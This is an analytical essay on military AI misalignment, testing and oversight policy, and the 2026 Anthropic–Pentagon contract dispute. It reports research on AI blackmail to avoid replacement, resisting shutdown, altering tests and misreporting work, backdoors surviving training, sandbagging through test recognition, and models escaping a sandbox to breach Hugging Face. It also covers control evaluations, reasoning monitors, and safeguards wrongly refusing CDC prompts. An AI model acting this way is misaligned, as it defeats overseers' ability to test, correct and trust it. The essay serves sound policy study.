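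Shanahan also defended Hamilton and wanted the Air Force to let him explain the problem to 20 reporters. DefenseScoop asked for an interview but received a short statement. The Air Force had said whether it ran the test, but it left outsiders to answer the useful question of how its testers would find such a fault. Nobody has shown that a programme ignored a later warning because of the episode, but as with the Sergeant York gun and the latrine fan, a story that nobody could document became better known than the evidence.

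### Tests in invented companies

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a more solid warning in June 2025. Its researchers gave leading models from several companies control of email in simulated businesses. The researchers then threatened to decommission the model or gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's instructions. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and could use this to prevent its replacement. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

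Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers accepted that a real office would seldom present a model with so many cues to misbehave at once. The objection is a good one, because the tests show that a model can behave this way but give little idea of how often it will. Artificial tests can still be valuable. In 1943 Admiral Lockwood's staff tested torpedoes by firing them at a cliff, knowing that the same firing pin would be used against ships. But nobody can yet inspect a language model's internal workings and confirm that whatever produced the blackmail would also operate in a headquarters.

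Evidence from more ordinary work is less dramatic but harder to dismiss. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use and found that it sometimes made claims that its own written reasoning contradicted. It invented facts and citations and claimed to have done things it had not done. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a programming task to appear successful, even when told not to. In a military staff office, software that behaved this way might report that every supply depot had confirmed its stocks when it had contacted only half of them.

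All such results are harder to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, it misbehaved more.

This could badly mislead a buyer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will see it misbehave in 9 percent of tests. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises eight tests in ten, they will see misbehaviour in only 2 percent. The new model would appear to misbehave less than a quarter as often, although its conduct in real use had not improved. Real models are less consistent than this, but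 a falling rate of misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety unless testers also know how many of the tests the model recognised.

Further training may not remove the problem. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger and then to cause harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived training meant to eliminate it. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show that it would arise by accident. A later experiment came closer to showing this, as models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to engage in sabotage and deception elsewhere. Ordinary safety training made them behave well on questions similar to the training questions, but not on other tasks.

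Developers have made uneven progress. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models but also especially prone to reward hacking. Both companies then released more capable models that misbehaved less. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist being shut down. Six months later, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's general AI service. The version that troops received may have behaved better, but the Pentagon needed its own evidence of that.

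### The July 2026 break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills in an isolated environment without internet access. They got out, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that the test answers were there. No person directed them. Critics could not dismiss this as an invented scenario, and CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

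The direct harm was small. Hugging Face confirmed that the models had reached a limited amount of internal data and some credentials, which it revoked. Its statement is valuable because the company, as the victim, had no interest in protecting OpenAI's reputation or making OpenAI's models look impressive. OpenAI apparently did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face described the attack publicly about a week later.

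The incident also has limits as a warning, because OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computers, not using them for ordinary office work. The models pursued a high score, as OpenAI had asked, but by a method it had not intended. This is specification gaming, and the models need not have formed any ambition of their own to do it. But the isolated environment was meant to contain them whatever they did, and an outsider was the first to notice the breach. A military unit that relied on the same kind of barrier would want to know how quickly it would notice a breach itself.

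Cheating on tests was already common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to. Cheating inflates test scores and can mislead buyers who rely on them. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated in one in six of those successes, it has completed only 50.

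Companies also have more reason to disclose an incident that harms an outsider than one that stays within their own systems. An OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had been "happening for a while". The number of public cases is therefore an unreliable measure of how many have occurred. The Navy's count of torpedo failures had a similar limitation, because it depended on what captains could see and chose to report.

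### Why more capability may not help

CNAS argues in its March paper that armed forces should treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. Unreliable systems usually improve as they become more capable, but misaligned ones may get worse. If a targeting program has learned to look for the wrong vehicles, for example, a sharper camera and a better algorithm will help it find more of them. Testing may also miss the fault, as it would have missed the one in the video-game agent that ignored the coin.

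Errors caused by a wrong goal are also more likely to accumulate. A logistics program that simply performs poorly sends too much fuel to one base and too little to another, and many of its mistakes cancel out. A program that has learned to minimise reported shortages might steadily favour the units that report most, and each decision would push the supply system further in the same direction. CNAS adds that such a system is more likely to work against attempts to correct it. This is the least certain part of the argument, because a simple program that has learned the wrong goal cannot recognise those attempts. The concern applies mainly to models that can reason about their own situation.

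CNAS begins with the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003 and says that the testing such incidents prompted has worked reasonably well for conventional software. That assessment is too favorable to the Army, whose tests kept finding the same classification errors without leading to a full repair. If armed forces struggled with faults that engineers could trace through written rules, they will probably struggle more with faults in trained networks.

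CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in war. Combat is full of situations that did not occur in training, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may need to withhold secrets, deceive an enemy or help somebody use force, and to do so only when authorised. Stories about military AI turning on its operators may also influence models trained on them. If so, the many articles about Hamilton's imaginary drone have slightly increased the risk of misalignment.

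These are plausible inferences, not measurements. CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models misbehave more. Armed forces also have some advantages over civilian users, since they are used to restricting access to information, they rehearse operations, and they can keep a system on a closed network. CNAS replies that commanders will come under pressure to relax these restrictions as models improve. A planning assistant is more useful if it can send orders, as is a cyber tool if it can reach the internet. Each relaxation can be sensible by itself, but together they can leave the system with far more power than anyone has tested it with.

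### How CNAS would buy and test

The most practical item in CNAS's advice is a control evaluation. Testers assume that a model has the wrong goals, rather than trying to prove that it has the right ones, and check whether the safeguards would catch it. A team of people plays the model, with the same access to email or computer code, and looks for ways to do harm undetected. If the team succeeds, the unit reduces the model's access or improves its monitoring. Armed forces already use this method against human spies. It does not depend on whether a model can recognise a test, because people carry out the attacks. Its weakness is that a very capable model might find a route that the team missed.

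CNAS also wants test sites that closely resemble real military networks, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. It recommends alignment specialists within the government and independent evaluators, since developers have an interest in the result. Buyers should ask for evidence of how a developer trained a model, because examining the finished product may not reveal what went wrong in training. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove some facts about its training without revealing trade secrets, but adapting them for this purpose is still a research problem.

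Part of the advice runs against normal procurement, because it says contracts should reward developers for keeping a model's reasoning readable, even when that reasoning is embarrassing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch a model planning to deceive. If an official reasonably refused to buy the model until such plans disappeared, the developer could train it not to write them down, and the buyer would lose the warning without removing the problem. The Navy faced a similar difficulty with its drone boats, where useful safety reports depended on sailors being willing to write something unwelcome.

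Finally, CNAS suggests that agencies with sensitive uses buy from at least two developers, so that one company's model can check another's. This protects against a fault peculiar to one model, but it helps less if both companies trained their models on similar text with similar methods. In 2003 Patriot units took agreement with each other as confirmation that a Navy jet was a missile, and two models could agree for equally bad reasons. A second supplier is most useful when someone has checked that the two models make different mistakes.

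### The case for imperfect alignment

Hegseth had set the Pentagon's direction two months before CNAS published its paper. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon also calls itself, tells its staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, must get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and this speed is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the research chief, may waive requirements not set by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Hegseth as saying, "we are blowing up these barriers."

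The strategy does not define alignment, but CDAO's online glossary defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. That is broader than whether a system pursues its assigned goal, so Hegseth may have had a wider range of complaints about AI in mind. On any ordinary reading, his sentence still covers systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the strategy makes no exception for them.

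There is a serious argument for adopting new AI models quickly. Commanders never have perfect tools, and keeping an old one also leads to deaths if an enemy can plan and strike faster. Many military uses of AI are clerical, and delaying them for elaborate safety reviews would waste effort. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress in May 2026 that his troops had used AI during the Iran war to turn top-secret intelligence, within seconds, into a version that drone operators were allowed to see. Refusing updates can also make misbehaviour more likely, because developers often fix faults in the next model. A force that had stayed with o3 because its testers knew it well would have kept a model with a marked tendency to game its rewards.

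Hegseth's approach also addresses some of the failures in earlier cases. Each of the strategy's seven leading projects has a single accountable leader who must show progress every month, whereas Watchkeeper's project team and manufacturer each waited for the other while a known fault remained in the software. The strategy calls for feedback from users "within days not years", which is how Ukrainian units improve their drones. The board cannot waive the law, so the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes remain in place.

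The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a newer model is safer. Both o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were upgrades, yet both showed more reward hacking than their predecessors. Under a rule based on release date, bad updates arrive as fast as good ones. Thirty days is also a short time to repeat tests on classified networks, and results from the previous model may not apply to its replacement. The strategy could have set the same target but required the model to pass a few tests of its conduct first, with a longer wait for uses that involve weapons or cyberattacks.

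Rapid feedback has the same limit here as it does for drone boats, because users rarely report a model that has convincingly faked its work. The strategy measures projects by how quickly they are deployed, how much they are used and how they affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. A project could do well on these measures with a model that people liked but wrongly trusted. The Pentagon would then have a specification gaming problem in its management as well as its software.

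No published estimate supports the comparison between the two risks. Hegseth may be right about most uses, but the strategy applies the same judgement to a program that summarises meetings and one that has access to an enemy's computer network, and the balance of risks is likely to differ between them.

### What Congress asked for

Congress had taken a slower approach in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1533 requires a team led by CDAO to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including how to test them and whether they comply with its ethical principles. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon had to establish the team by 1 June 2026, the team must finish the method by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

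By then the models in use today will be long out of date. If CDAO meets its 30-day target, troops could get a model released in February 2026 in March, use it for a year and stop using it before anyone has applied the new method to it. A method that covers everything from translation to targeting takes time to write, but Congress could have asked for a short interim test while the team worked on the full one.

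The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year. This threshold sensibly excludes hundreds of small experiments, but the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A model that helps 40 specialists attack foreign networks would fall below the threshold, though CNAS considers cyber models among the most worrying because a misaligned one might copy itself beyond its operators' reach. A program that answers questions about travel expenses could easily exceed 500 users. The act separately tells the team to consider the risk of each use, so the team could still choose to cover small but dangerous systems.

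Section 1535 deals more directly with future dangers by creating an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must prepare a policy for evaluating and adopting advanced AI, including systems that approach human-level general ability, and for limiting its risks. Its leaders, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are among the Pentagon officials with the most power to act on a warning. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

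Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Its members already have demanding jobs, and Basumallik and colleagues think they may be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates who will write a report but avoid the difficult decisions. The Pentagon was supposed to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans in March, but by 30 June there was no public sign that the committee existed, and none seems to have appeared since. The law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting without one. If it started on time and met every quarter, it would have had about four meetings before its report was due.

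In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office therefore presumably still leads the section 1533 team. Its Responsible AI Division has the most relevant experience but is understaffed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University objected to treating responsible AI work as something that slows adoption. He told Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI", because operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do.

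### The president's memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 comes closer than the January strategy to naming the problem of wrong goals. Under assurance, one of the four pillars of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), national security agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability means the ability to monitor and correct the system. A model that had learned the wrong goal would fail the steerability requirement even if it never broke down.

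Other parts of the memorandum are less suited to the problem. It defines AI incident response as dealing with malfunctions, attacks and other events that degrade performance or cause data loss, but a misaligned model might do neither. The OpenAI models performed extremely well in July, and a similar event inside a military network might not count as an incident until somebody lost data. Much of the assurance pillar concerns a different risk, that a supplier might switch off or alter a system troops depend on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the whole document as a shift from putting governance first to prioritizing adoption.

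The memorandum gave the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and, with other officials, to write a joint strategy for managing its risks. It also calls for an AI test range and for research into steerability and control. These could support the realistic testing that CNAS recommends, but the president attached no new money to them. The test range and much of the research depend on funding from Congress.

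There is no public confirmation that officials met either deadline. They may have done so in secret, because the memorandum allows them to keep the test methods classified and publish only what is appropriate. Secrecy is reasonable for tests that a model or an enemy might learn to evade, but if the methods stay secret, Congress will have to ask whether they test for wrong goals or only for ordinary errors and security holes.

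In late September the White House added an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with six leading AI developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes both as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The director of national intelligence may let the developers set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Their participation is useful because they know most about their models. But the Bureau of Ordnance also knew most about its torpedoes, and it was an outsider who proved, in a test with a fishing net, that they ran too deep.

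### Caution from commanders

Some senior officers have asked for more care without opposing AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need confidence that it would use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", which is a good practical definition of alignment for a weapon. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that a Pentagon official, asked about his remarks, said the aim was to help troops find and strike targets faster.

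Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks the public underestimates how cautious the military is about new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, and a system that hits the wrong people is a failure for them too. This incentive is a safeguard that does not depend on any office in Washington. It works best when commanders can see the risk. Patriot's crews and their commanders also wanted to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, but the Army had taught them to trust the system.

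Bradley has more power than most officers who issue such warnings, because his command buys some of its own equipment and has its own acquisition chief. He could require evidence about a model's goals before his troops used it. But he set no such rule in his published remarks, and his staff gave no sign of one at the conference, where they mainly described AI as a way to save time on routine work.

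The state of the official responses in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Response | Owner | Money | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January AI strategy | CDAO and the research chief | Existing AI budgets and other funds from Congress | New models within 30 days of release | Commercial models available to staff; no known figures on the 30-day target or on waivers |
| Section 1533: assessing models | Team led by CDAO | Unclear | Method by June 2027; assessments by January 2028 | None known |
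| Section 1535: steering committee | Deputy secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | None of its own | Report by 31 January 2027 | None known |
| June memorandum: assurance | Defence secretary and intelligence chiefs | None added | Test methods and risk strategy by 3 October 2026 | None known; may be classified |
| Bradley's call for caution | Nobody named | None | None | None known |

The main deadlines in the two sections of the defence act have not arrived, so it would be unfair to call the sections failures. The clearer difference is how quickly officials moved to set up a new command compared with the steering committee. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, officials had a memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare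 Command*. By then, the steering committee should have existed for eight months, and outsiders still could not tell whether it did.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has put more public money into finding such faults than the United States. CNAS's July article puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about $88 million a year, against roughly $10 million for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the institute is a civilian body and does not decide what the British armed forces buy. The Ministry of Defence issued its AI rules, JSP 936, before most of the evidence described here appeared, and the officers who apply them will need someone to brief them on the institute's findings.

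NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dealing with an AI system that pursues the wrong goal would require similar abilities, but NATO adopted the principle before the recent warnings and leaves its members to apply it to their own weapons. There is no clear public evidence that the warnings have changed what the alliance tests or buys.

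Less is known about China. According to CNAS, the People's Liberation Army has been looking for ways to use large language models in its command and intelligence systems. Chinese leaders see AI as a chance to offset American strengths. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no published means of verification and does not cover the planning and intelligence software that might inform that decision. Officials in either country who favour speed can cite the other's plans, whether China's programme or Hegseth's strategy, as a reason not to wait.

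## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its Claude models were not reliable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and refused to supply them for that purpose. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Hegseth then used laws that Congress had written to stop sabotage to bar the company from military work. A federal court in California ruled against him in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for him in September. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon tested whether the warning was right.

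### The warning and the two refusals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that take people out of the decision altogether, and that supplying them for that purpose would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

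A company that says its own product is unfit for a job is usually worth believing, and Anthropic risked losing a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But Amodei's public statement offered little evidence for the warning. It gives no error rate and describes no test. He gave more detail in e-mails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January he told Michael that the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

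Anthropic also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, mainly for a different reason. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would make this problem worse. In the e-mails, the company also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Engineers could settle much of the weapons claim by experiment, but the surveillance objection is a view about liberty and law. Anthropic negotiated over both together, which made it easier for officials to treat both objections as political.

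Both limits had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. They allowed intelligence analysis, operational planning and offensive cyber operations. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, and officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company dropped most of them but kept these two.

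### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 turned that request into a rule by requiring the words "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Suppliers normally prohibit certain uses of their models. Under the new clause, the only limits are the law and the Pentagon's own orders, including the autonomous weapons directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that signs the clause has to trust the Pentagon to act on faults that the supplier may already know about.

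Officials defended the clause partly as a matter of authority. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. They also argued that limits set by a supplier were dangerous in battle. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. The armed forces would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

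The argument from authority is strong because elected leaders, unlike software companies, answer to voters for a war. A limit that looks clear in an office may also be unworkable in combat. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. There would be no time for that call with a missile incoming. Safeguards had also blocked legitimate work before. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

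The claim about battlefield sabotage was weaker, because once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government's lawyers eventually stopped disputing this. Both of Anthropic's limits on Claude's use were promises in a contract, so a unit that broke them would have risked a legal dispute, but its software would have kept working.

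### Ultimatum, war and removal

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated its product as essential to it.

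Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael, whose memo had given the reasons for the designation, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

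By then the United States was at war with Iran, and American forces used Claude in the campaign while they were supposed to be phasing it out. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting systems and about a strike on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have broken the company's limits.

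His answer shows that those limits were narrow. They covered weapons that act without a person, but not software that suggests targets for a person to approve. The Pentagon's directive mostly leaves out such software too. His answer also shows a weakness of AI suppliers as a source of warnings. Anthropic cannot see what troops ask Claude or how it responds, so the company can warn about faults that appear in its own tests but may never learn of those that appear in war. After a Watchkeeper crash, by contrast, investigators could read the flight computer's records and question the manufacturer about them.

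In May the Pentagon widened access to its classified networks from one AI supplier to eight, giving the armed forces alternatives to Anthropic, the first company to put a leading model on those networks. In July the Air Force wrote to contractors telling them to remove Anthropic products by 1 September, 180 days after the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the removal. Some in the administration seemed less committed to the ban. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. By early October, according to the BBC, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data and targeting software.

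### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, both meant to stop someone from sabotaging or subverting government systems through their suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
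| First ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Late November | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government. Officials' conduct supported her conclusion. In April, according to news reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

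On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to make the armed forces keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war (*Order*, 2026). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

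What the majority feared is technically possible. Anthropic's experiments with planted behaviour suggest that a determined supplier might be able to hide a refusal from the Pentagon's testers. But any developer could do the same, including the eight with access to classified networks. Unlike the others, Anthropic had said openly what it would not do. Lin thought it would be odd for a company planning sabotage to spend months in cordial negotiation first.

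Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still undecided on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. No decision was publicly known in early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling protects contractors who use Claude for other customers, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy anything.

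### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By the company's account, the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction rules out little, because the directive lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgement is appropriate. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the Pentagon changed its policy.

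OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that this "safety layer" was "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business Anthropic was losing. A working safety layer could do more than Anthropic's limits, which Anthropic could not enforce. It could also block a request in the middle of an operation, the danger Michael had described. If the Pentagon knowingly accepted that risk from OpenAI, it probably objected less to the risk than to a supplier claiming the right to decide which uses were acceptable.

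### Whether anyone tested the claim

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before troops use it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's and with a baseline. Such tests can show whether Claude summarises intelligence well, but Lin's detailed account of the evidence mentions no test of whether it can select targets safely without supervision. Michael wrote his memo about Anthropic's trustworthiness and did not try to show that the company had underrated Claude.

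One explanation is that nobody planned to use Claude in this way. The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use the model for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Testers have little reason to test a product for a use that nobody plans, and the directive would require tests if the plan changed. But the Pentagon was demanding the right to change the plan, so it had some reason to test the model for those uses beforehand.

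A convincing test would take work. By the same arithmetic as for the drone boats, 300 simulated engagements without a mistake would suggest that a model attacks the wrong target less than once in 100. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Computers can run that many, but the simulations would have to resemble real combat, and the model might recognise them as tests. Testers would also have to start again with each release, because Anthropic replaces a Claude model instead of updating it. Still, a few hundred simulated engagements could have exposed a serious weakness, or given Anthropic a reason to reconsider. The joint research that Amodei had offered would have been an obvious opportunity to run them.

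At the hearing in May, the judges treated Claude's unpredictability as a reason to let Hegseth keep it out of the Pentagon. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had given much the same reason for not allowing Claude to be used in autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying more of other companies' models, which are also black boxes.

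### What other suppliers may conclude

Suppliers often know about a fault before the armed forces do, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Thales did not tell the Army's operators about its limits on Watchkeeper's landings, though a Raytheon employee did warn a Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003.

Anthropic's experience gives suppliers another reason to stay silent. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from military contractors and related clients. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage "professional debate" about the technology's dangers. All of them had an interest in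 the case, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage, so their statements are better evidence of suppliers' fears than of their actual losses from the ban.

The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin concluded that the publicity had led to the punishment. Another supplier could conclude from either account that it should sign the clause and keep any doubts out of the newspapers. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. A buyer who prefers vendors that raise no concerns will hear about fewer faults, but those vendors' models may be no more reliable.

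The dispute may discourage private warnings less than public ones. Michael and Amodei exchanged detailed and courteous e-mails for three months, and the first known threat of a designation came only after the dispute had reached the press. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can still send the Pentagon a frank report on what its model does badly, though outsiders would not know whether it had sent one or whether anyone had read it.

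### A quarrel about authority

Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that the dispute was not about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but argues that the danger comes from a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. On this view, the Pentagon would have rejected Anthropic's terms even for a flawless product, and the dispute would reveal little about how the department treats technical warnings.

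Much of the evidence fits that reading. Hegseth did not dispute the concerns, and the Pentagon said it had no plan to use Claude in the forbidden ways. Anthropic also presented its limits as more than engineering advice. It said that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company, which suggests that it was not just concerned about a fault that a later model might not have.

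The reply explains why the Pentagon punished Anthropic better than it explains why the Pentagon did not test the company's claim. The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and still accepted its offer of research, or asked its own testers to examine the claim, without giving the company a veto. It could also have protected its authority by switching to another supplier. Anthropic never disputed its right to do that, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon rejects technical warnings as such, and stronger evidence that a warning can go unexamined when it is presented as a contract term.

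Anthropic could have accepted the clause but attached a written statement that Claude had not passed any test for choosing targets unsupervised, and required a named officer to sign before anyone used it that way. This would have left the decision with the Pentagon and made the officer who signed answerable for it. But such statements are easy to ignore, as was the stated range of Watchkeeper's altimeters.
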